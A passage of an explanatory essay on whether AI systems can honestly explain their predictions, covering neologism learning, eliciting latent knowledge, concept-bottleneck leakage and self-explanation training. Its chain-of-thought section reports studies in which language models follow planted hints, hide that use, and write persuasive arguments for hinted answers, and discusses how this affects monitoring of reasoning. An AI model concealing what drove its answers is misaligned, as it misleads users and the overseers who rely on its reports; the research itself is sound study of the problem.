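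We also don't know whether the comments describe how the players came to solve more puzzles. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected the players to explain their moves using general theories about what makes a move good, and grandmasters know unusually many of those. A player could pick up a feel for AlphaZero's style from the examples and then justify each move with whichever textbook principle fits best. The comment would then be a post-hoc rationalisation, even if the move was right and every claim about the board was true.

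The score alone can't show whether players learned the idea, because it measures agreement with AlphaZero's solution, and a player can find the right move for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues withheld the individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't compare each player's moves with the reasons the player gave.

The researchers tried to describe one concept. They wrote that it "seems to exploit tactical motifs" that use the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, and that it often improves the placement of the player's pieces. This description could fit many good chess moves. They warn that their descriptions may not capture the full depth of the concepts and that it may not be clear what the example positions have in common. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so the player probably learned something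 more specific than the description.

Biederman and Shiffrar's work on chick sexing suggests how to test such a description. Researchers could give it to strong players who have seen none of the examples, see whether those players solve more puzzles, and then check their mistakes. Players who have learned the concept should sometimes apply it where it doesn't work, and choose the same wrong moves as the student network that trained on the prototypes. Without a test like this, the description is at most a plausible explanation.

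### Would new words help?

Language may be part of the trouble with such descriptions. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, so people will need new words for the machines' concepts. One of their examples is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, and Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it.

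They prefer a new word to a long description for several reasons. A word is short enough to use in conversation and combines with other words. It also has to be useful in many situations, which keeps it from becoming too detailed or too vague. The reason most relevant to honesty is that a new word helps guard against confirmation bias. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call it sentiment_M, where M stands for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. This seems like good advice even for someone who doubts the rest of the argument. If the model's pattern overlaps with "optic disc shape" but isn't the same, using an unfamiliar label at least avoids claiming more than anybody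 knows.

One objection is that we don't need new words, because we can describe a new thing by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but reply that it would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of using the word. They also mention *gezelligheid*, a Dutch word with no English equivalent, but then explain it in about a dozen English words, which somewhat supports the objection. People may need a new word to discuss a concept efficiently without needing one to explain it truthfully once. For the patient, the description is the hard part, and a new word is useful only after somebody has supplied the description or some good examples.

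Hewitt and colleagues recognise this limit when they write that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. If the grandmasters' results hold up, they show that people can also begin to grasp a concept without having a word for it.

Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve and become more like us. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples, and that superhuman systems should widen the gap, since by definition they can do things we don't know how to do. The AlphaZero results only loosely fit this view, because AlphaZero learned many human concepts without being shown any, and its unfamiliar ones were close enough to human chess for grandmasters to appreciate.

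### Asking a model to define a new word

A new word can also serve as a way of questioning a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), the researchers taught a language model new words and then asked it what they meant. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method is as follows:

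1. Add one new word to the vocabulary. Copy its embedding from an existing word that has nothing to do with the behaviour to be taught.
2. Collect questions followed by a request for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Pair each with a response that shows the behaviour, such as flattery, and one that does not.
3. Adjust only the new embedding until the model favours the flattering responses. Everything else in the model stays fixed.
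4. Ask the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a description of such answers.
5. Put the synonym or description in place of the new word, and measure whether it produces the same behaviour. The researchers call this plug-in evaluation.

Plug-in evaluation treats the definition as a claim and tests it, in the spirit of Jacovi and Goldberg. The score is the share of the gap that the request closes:

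score = (result − ordinary result) / (result in training examples − ordinary result)

A score of 0% means nothing changed, and 100% means the behaviour was as strong as in the training examples. For the long definitions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini, condense the answers into one instruction.

| Behaviour taught | New word | Long definition | First synonym |
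|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long definitions did well, which is surprising because Gemma's training had included only examples, with no descriptions of the new words, and had changed only one embedding. Hewitt and colleagues still warn against assuming that such definitions are useful, because they may be unrelated to the behaviour or made up.

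The single synonyms show why the warning is needed. For the word that meant frequent use of "like", Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These have nothing to do with "like", but the researchers had copied the word's starting embedding from "single". For the word that meant short answers, Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and the starting word was "accurate". Gemma seems to have been partly defining the starting word rather than what training had added. Someone who saw only "exact" and "precise" might have accepted them as a subtle description of brevity. The "like" synonyms had plug-in scores between 1% and 5%, which correctly indicated that they were useless.

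Other definitions pass the test but may still be inaccurate. The instruction for wrong answers scored 127%, and it included replying with a random string of characters, misspelling words and leaving sentences unfinished. Gibberish is not a correct answer, but someone who had read this definition would not expect a confident factual mistake. The test measures whether a definition is enough to produce the behaviour, and many different instructions can do that.

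It is also unclear how much of the long definitions is Gemma's own account. Gemini wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to the questions, along with answers given without the new word. In the case of "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed Gemma using "like" more often in its answers. If so, Gemini based the definition on Gemma's behaviour rather than on anything Gemma reported. Researchers could test this by giving Gemini only answers that Gemma wrote to ordinary questions under the new word's influence, with no questions about the word's meaning, and checking whether the definitions were as good.

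The strangest result came from an informal trial with the word for single-sentence answers. One of the synonyms that Gemma listed was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has an effect on models that people would not expect. It is the reverse of the optic disc story, since it is to some extent true of the model but hardly anyone would find it convincing. (It may not be completely alien. Asked for "a lack answer" about tiramisu, a person might also produce something with a lot missing.)

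*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method with another model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and one for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%. An ordinary English instruction did about as well for short answers (94.8%) and better for child-friendly ones (85.7%). When the researchers used both new words together, the effect on child-friendliness fell to 23.4%, which counts against the idea that new words will combine as freely as old ones.

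The synonyms were better this time. The model gave "brief" and "succinct" for one word and "childlike" and "simple" for the other, although both embeddings had started as copies of "general", so a model's synonyms do not always reflect the starting word. But when asked to describe child-friendly answers, the model sometimes produced non-words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues consider whether it had built a new term out of meaningful parts, but they hypothesize that it failed to produce the new word correctly because it had never been shown that word in a response. A reader could easily mistake such a non-word for evidence of a machine concept.

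In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers could already describe the behaviour they started with, so they could tell whether a definition was good. *Concept Tokens* (2026) relies even more on existing descriptions, because it trains the new word on written definitions instead of examples. That may be a good way to pass a human concept to a model, but it cannot help with a feature that nobody can define.

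Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closest to a concept without a name when they taught Gemma a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no word for this quality and cannot reliably recognize it. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. The responses were not just shorter, because only 4% were short when the researchers asked for this quality together with plenty of numbers. The researchers reported how well the word controlled Gemma's answers, but not what Gemma said when asked to define it.

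## Why might training reward a plausible story over a true report?

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues could check Gemma's definition of a new word by putting the definition into a request and measuring the responses. People who train a reporter to explain predictions usually have no such check. They judge how good its explanations look and train it to produce more like the good-looking ones. If they can't tell a true explanation from a merely convincing one, nothing in the training favours the true one.

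*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond and is run by an AI system. The system's predictor takes a camera feed and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if it shows the diamond still in place. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake picture in front of the camera, so that the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues wanted to attach a reporter to the predictor and ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there.

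The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and reward it for matching their answers. At least two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that.

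When people can tell what happened, their conclusion is true, so the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and earn the same score. The two reporters disagree only where the video misleads people, and nobody can supply the right answer for those cases. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator loses points for correct answers.

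For the retinal patient, a human simulator would produce the familiar sentence about the optic disc. The diamond is an easier case because everybody knows what a diamond is. Christiano and colleagues chose to consider only straightforward questions with clearly wrong answers, and "Why did the model predict female?" isn't such a question if the true answer has no name. But "Did the shape of the disc affect the output?" does have a clearly wrong answer, and a direct translator would answer no. So a reporter can clearly fail on an unnoticed feature even if nobody knows what a complete answer would be.

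### When honesty scores worse

Training can also favour a plausible story over a true report. In an invented example, raters score a model's explanations for 1,000 photographs from 0 to 1. The model relied on a feature that doctors know and can check in 900 cases, and on an unnoticed feature in the other 100.

| Reporter | 900 checkable cases | 100 cases with an unnoticed feature | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
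| Direct translator | 0.9 | 0.3, for "a pattern I cannot name" | 0.84 |
| Human simulator | 0.9 | 0.8, for a familiar reason | 0.89 |

The averages are 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89. Training therefore moves the reporter towards the familiar reason, which is false in all 100 cases. If unnoticed features were rarer, the gap would shrink but never reverse. If the raters dropped those 100 cases, the reporters would tie at 0.9 and training would favour neither.

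Catching false stories works better than giving more credit for admitting ignorance. If "a pattern I cannot name" always scored 0.85, a reporter could also use it for checkable cases in which the true explanation is awkward and likely to score lower. Suppose instead that this admission scores 0.3, a false story scores 0.8 if it passes and 0 if an auditor catches it, and auditors never reject a true report. Honesty then scores higher on average once auditors catch more than 62.5% of false stories, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. If a caught story scores −1 rather than 0, they need to catch only about 28%. The auditors do need some way to spot a false story other than reading it.

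### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues looked for remedies through a game in which one side proposes a way to train the reporter and the other describes a situation where that training would still produce a human simulator. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, because they wanted a method that works however the predictor works internally. A counterexample therefore doesn't show that a remedy would fail in practice.

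Some remedies improve the answers that people supply. For example, the person who plans a theft could label the result, since they know about tricks that onlookers would miss. But the reporter could then simulate an onlooker who checks for every trick a human could think of. This reporter would pass training and still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world. But training a network may take less compute to discover patterns than any process that also explains them. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system might need far more compute to train. This counterexample seems the most relevant to unnoticed features, because the retinal networks learned in 2017 to predict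 sex and researchers are still trying to explain how.

A more speculative remedy is to search for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have them adopt it. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues use the term *ontology mismatch* for cases where the machine divides up the world so differently that familiar concepts have no obvious counterparts.

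Other remedies leave the answers alone and penalise some property that human simulators should have.

| What training penalises | Why this should hurt the human simulator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of how people think | If the predictor is big enough, translating it is more complex still |
| Computing time | It has to redo a person's reasoning, while the translator can look up finished results | A person's reasoning may be cheap to imitate on the training cases |
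| Relying on late steps of the prediction | It needs the finished video | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice a theft, before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which every predictor produces | The reporter can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistency between similar cases | It mentions tampering only where people could see it | The reporter can learn to look consistent |

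In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* cover 197 proposals, for which it awarded $274,000, and give counterexamples to the main types. One type rewards a reporter if its answers help another AI system with some task. The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Another type starts with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is probably easiest, and updates the reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. However, the predictor may at some point add a completely different way of predicting, and simulating a human could be the easiest way for the reporter to cover the new part.

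*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that resembles an idea from the prize competition. It trains a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each evaluator is. People then ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered labelling judgments in this way and worried that training contains no examples from an ideal evaluator. A model can learn how evaluators at each real level of quality judge answers and still respond badly when asked for a level that never occurred in training. Experiments could test whether this happens in practice.

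In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. In 2026 the clearest theoretical result is negative. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an answer y to a question about some fact Y as honest if

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible answer ŷ

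where Pr is the system's own probability. An honest answer is thus the system's best guess, which may be wrong. They then prove two results about systems that answer optimally, by the standard they were trained on, under any change in conditions:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every such system simulates the evaluator.
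2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, unless it has some other way to choose between systems that score equally well.

They give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. Even if the engineer labels every training example correctly, a system that predicts the truth and one that predicts the engineer's verdict will differ on a bug too subtle for the engineer to see. The raters in the invented example are easier to simulate, because their mistaken preference for familiar reasons follows a very simple pattern.

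"Impossibility" here means that training on feedback alone can't guarantee honesty. The second theorem does not show that a simulator is likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine the network's activations as well as its answers. Also, no real system answers optimally under all conditions. The main limitation for unnoticed features is that Friedl and colleagues assume the developers and the system represent the world using the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. A feature that people have no concept of violates that assumption, which probably makes the problem harder.

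### Forcing a network to use our concepts

One response is to design a network that can only reason in human terms. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an image on concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then predicts the label, such as the species of a bird, from those scores. The scores serve as the explanation. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Developers often train both stages together by minimising

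error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Suppose someone builds such a model for retinas, with "oval disc" as one of its concepts, and the angle of the forking veins would improve the prediction of sex. The network has no score for that angle, but it could output 0.81 for an oval disc in an eye with narrow forks and 0.84 for an equally oval disc in an eye with wide ones. This would hardly change the error in the concept scores, and the second stage could use the difference to predict sex. The patient would see "oval disc: 0.84" and reasonably assume that the shape of the disc had mattered.

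Researchers call this *leakage*. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The inequality means the representation contains more information about the label than the concept's true value does.

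*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in which a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even with high accuracy, using only two concepts that were uninformative about the task. If the concepts were "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", a network given yes or no answers would get the 3s and 4s right and have to guess the other eight digits, for an accuracy of about 60%. But the concept scores are decimals, and an 8 looks more like a 3 than a 1 does, so even low scores contain clues about the digit.

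*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs. It measured how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label, and about one another, than the concepts' true values do.

| Design | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
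| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not mean much. The energy-based design has the best leakage score, near zero, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A developer who chose a design by leakage score would therefore get explanations built from concepts that may describe the bird accurately but play no part in identifying the species.

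Several repairs are meant to limit the information the scores can carry. One removes the decimals by rounding each score to yes or no before it reaches the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc version of the information bottleneck, a more general principle that a representation should contain everything about its own concept and nothing else. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information about the label that the decimals provide beyond the yes-or-no values.

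*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a design that models how concepts depend on one another, and tests whether this creates a new route for leakage. One test scrambles the concepts to remove their meaning. If nothing leaks, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes and 1% on one with a hundred. Another test replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should not reduce accuracy if the second stage uses what the concepts mean. The new design showed no sign of leakage in these tests, while an older one that uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

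Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal because people rarely list every concept a task needs. If nobody included "scales", for example, a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. In an experiment with bird species, an incomplete list of concepts hurt the performance of models that limited leakage more than that of other models. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends "benign" leakage, which improves accuracy while still letting an expert correct a concept and get a better prediction.

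That is a reasonable way to build a useful model, but it doesn't make the explanation honest. A feature no one has noticed can't be on the list. A strict bottleneck can't use it and may predict worse, while a leaky one can use it and report it under another concept's name. Even if an expert's corrections worked perfectly in the leaky model, the patient would still be told about the disc when the forks had changed the prediction. Some designs add a separate channel for information that the named concepts don't cover. A developer who measured how much a prediction depended on that channel could at least tell the patient that it was based partly on something unnamed.

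### Hints that language models don't mention

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people often treat it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 of 35 medical AI papers relied on chains of thought as such a record for their central claims. But a chain of thought can be a post-hoc rationalisation, much like the explanations people gave in Nisbett and Wilson's examples.

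Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position. When it held a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer and never mentioned the position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted six kinds of hint into questions and counted how often models that produce long chains of thought acknowledged using them. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate greater honesty. When reinforcement learning rewarded answers that exploited a hint, Chen and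 colleagues found that the models used the hints more but mentioned this less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not encourage the models to report how they had reached it.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Ask each model 498 multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
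3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the hint mattered.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
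| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found, and Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit.

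The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. A different procedure, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer, so the lower figure is probably a better estimate of how often the model admits this.

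People who see only the final answer learn much less than people who can also read the chain of thought. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression. Some of the gap may be due to brevity, since a short answer has little room for keywords, but either way the reader doesn't learn about the hint.

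*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that researchers read too much into hint tests. These tests show whether a model reports one known influence, and a chain of thought can omit that influence while still containing reasoning that affects the answer. This is a fair point about how much of a chain of thought is false, but it is less helpful to someone who asked why the model gave its answer, if the hint changed that answer.

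The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions to look for models that leaned towards "yes" or "no" on a topic regardless of the facts. These models often wrote reasoning to support the answer they leaned towards.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) found a limit to this concealment. They tested 11 models on questions that the models could usually answer correctly without help. When a hint simply gave a wrong answer, all 11 followed it more often than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 concealed the most, following hints without acknowledgement 38 percentage points more often than it chose those answers with no hint. But when a hint required a calculation, such as working out the answer from a formula, most models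 followed it without acknowledgement only about as often as expected by chance. Many of the calculations were too hard for the models to do without writing them down, so using the hint left a trace in the text.

That is encouraging for people who monitor chains of thought, but it probably doesn't help much with unnoticed features in photographs. The retinal networks recognise their pattern without writing anything, and a model that can do the same doesn't have to put the pattern into words.

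Dhoot and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether training encourages plausible stories. They gave the same 100 questions with simple hints to four versions of OLMo-3, which its developers had published from successive stages of training. The version trained on example responses followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, then wrote that the hint disagreed and that it was going with the hint. The next stage trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It then followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not restore the earlier openness.

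This closely resembles the invented reward example. However, the evidence comes from only one family of models, and concealment increased only slightly. Dhoot and colleagues also did not examine whether the preferred responses contained more convincing stories than the rejected ones, so something else about that stage may have caused the change.

The tests closest to the retinal case use images. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects in a photograph was nearer to the camera, and planted cues such as a thicker box around one of them. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason were more open about these cues than the others, but they mentioned visual cues less often than written ones. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box or which side an object was on.

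The team also used photographs in which a cue is linked to the answer without anybody planting it. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, they often reported relying on the background. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, their accuracy depended on the person's sex, because blond hair is more common among the women in the collection, but none of them reported using the person's sex. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If they are right, models will probably not mention features that no human has noticed, because nobody has written that relying on those features is reasonable.

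Barez and colleagues recount a study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other features contributed to the exact calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. A human simulator would give the same explanation, since that is how people explain addition.

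Even here, the researchers could describe what the model had left out, as they could for every hint and cue in these experiments. A judge can search a chain of thought for "professor" because the researchers planted the professor, but there is no word to search for when nobody has noticed the feature. One of Young's six hints moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Young left it out of the comparison between hints because it changed only 186 answers and added no text for a keyword search to detect. This is a mild version of the problem, since anybody can describe that cue in a sentence. If a model hides influences that it could easily name, we should doubt its explanations of those that it can't, but a model that admits every hint might still have no way to report an unnoticed feature.

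## Can a model be trained to describe its own internal features?

A chain of thought contains only what a model wrote down. A reporter that reads the model's activations could in principle draw on anything the model computed, including a feature no human has noticed, which is why Christiano and colleagues hoped to train a direct translator. But training one requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody can look at a list of 4,096 numbers and write down what it means. Researchers working on language models have obtained correct descriptions from several sources. The choice of source matters because a reporter is unlikely to learn to report things that never appear in the descriptions it is trained on.

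### Answers from other tools

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their answers from tools that researchers already use to study networks. The main one was the *sparse autoencoder*. A single number in an activation rarely stands for one idea, because networks spread each idea over many numbers and reuse each number for many ideas. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by learning a long list of directions and rewriting each activation h as

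h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here the d's are the directions, b is a constant, and the a's are strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one activation. Training makes the sum match h as closely as possible while keeping the number of non-zero strengths small. For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, Li and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 131,000 directions per layer, 32 times the number of values in the activation. Researchers call these directions features. They help to rebuild the activation, but that doesn't establish that the model's output depends on them.

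None of this requires words, so a direction could easily stand for something nobody has named. To label a direction afterwards, somebody collects the passages in which it is strongest, and a person or a language model writes a short label for what the passages have in common. If a direction is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names".

Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which they call explainers, to answer three kinds of question about another model that stayed fixed:

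- What kind of text makes this direction strong? The correct answers were labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection.
- What happens to the output if part of the activations comes from a different prompt? For "Paris is the capital of", the researchers inserted activations from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what.
- What happens to the output if part of the input is missing? They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and ran the model with and without them.

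They scored the descriptions of directions in two ways. A language model rated how closely a description matched the label. A separate "simulator" model used the description to predict where in a text the direction would be strong, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the direction's actual strength. The simulator can also score descriptions of whole activations, which have no labels. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, multiplied by 100.

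| Source of the description | Match with label | Simulator score, new directions | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous release), trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (a different family), trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (much larger), trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar direction in the training set | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
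| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| The original labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has "privileged access" to its own workings, because the model they studied learned to explain itself better than Qwen or the larger Llama learned to explain it. It also learned faster than Qwen. With 0.8% of the training directions, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

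But the previous release of Llama did just as well, even though it was not explaining itself. Similar activations seem to be what helps, as Li and colleagues also suggest. Llama-3.1-70B needs an extra layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. When they trained that layer beforehand to align the two models, the score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The term "privileged access" therefore sounds more like introspection than the evidence warrants. A developer who wants a reporter should start from the model itself or a close copy, and it may not matter which.

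Explainers also learned to predict the results of experiments on the fixed model, which here was Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the effect of inserted activations exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama and 5.0% for an untrained Qwen. For the effect of hints, the figures were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. About half of the hints changed the answer, but the untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training can therefore largely correct the failure to mention hints, at least for the kinds of hints the explainer was trained on.

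An explainer of this kind probably could not report a feature that has no name if it learned from labels. Whoever writes a label has to see what a set of passages has in common, and people and language models mostly recognise patterns that they already have words for. Every direction in the training set also came with a label, however poor, so the explainer's training included no case where the right answer was that no description fits. Many labels must be poor, since even the original labels predicted a direction's strength with an average correlation of only 0.43, which is roughly a fifth of the variation, though some of the shortfall comes from the simulator. When the best available label predicts badly, developers could make the training answer "a pattern I cannot name", so that the explainer has a chance to learn when to give it.

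The questions about missing input are more promising because we can answer them by running the model again. For a retinal network, we can test whether blurring the small veins lowers the output even if nobody has a word for what is in the veins, but somebody has to think of that test first.

### Finding the word that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, also got their answers by rerunning the model, but they tried every word in the input and not just one that they had planted. Suppose that a model reads "I hate waking up early" and classifies it as negative. The researchers blank out each word in turn and compute its influence:

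influence of word w = p(prediction | whole text) − p(prediction | text without w)

If "hate" influences the prediction most, the correct one-word explanation is "hate". The model could give this explanation in three styles. It could name the word, rewrite the sentence with the word blanked out, or replace the word so that the prediction flips ("I love waking up early"). The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Tulu-2, an open language model, on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples so that the models would not lose their other skills.

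Doi and colleagues tested each explanation by editing the text accordingly and checking whether the prediction changed. On sentiment, one-word explanations passed at the following rates.

| Style | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12% → 30% | 14% → 26% |
| Blank out the word | 10% → 27% | 11% → 20% |
| Replace the word | 17% → 24% | 30% → 60% |

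Across all three classification tasks, the share rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on correct classifications instead of explanations mostly did not help, so the models hadn't just become better at the tasks. Models trained in one style also improved in the others, which suggests that they learned something about their own predictions and not only a format.

The shares are still low, but the constructed explanations themselves set a low ceiling. When Doi and colleagues tested them, naming the most influential word passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Removing a single word often isn't enough to flip a prediction, and the test counts that as a failure even if the word influenced the prediction.

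This method doesn't favour familiar reasons. If a model relied on a comma or the word "the", the constructed explanation would name it, even if nobody found that sensible. The method could therefore reveal an unexpected cue, as long as the cue is a word or punctuation mark. If a model relied on the rhythm of a sentence, the explanation would still name one of the words, and the reader would make the same mistake as the doctor who saw the optic disc highlighted on a heat map.

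### Questions with known answers

Another way to get correct answers is to choose what goes into the activations. If a developer instructs a model to talk like a pirate and records its activations, the developer already knows the answer to "How does the assistant talk?" Pan and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2024. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended it to about a million examples in *Activation Oracles*, which is also their name for the resulting reporters.

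An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that it reads. Its prompt contains a few placeholder symbols followed by a question. At each placeholder, the developers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

‖h‖ is the length of h, so the formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction. The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Some training questions were about hidden instructions like the one about pirates, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text ("Is this sentiment positive?"). In a third group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activation, which requires no labels.

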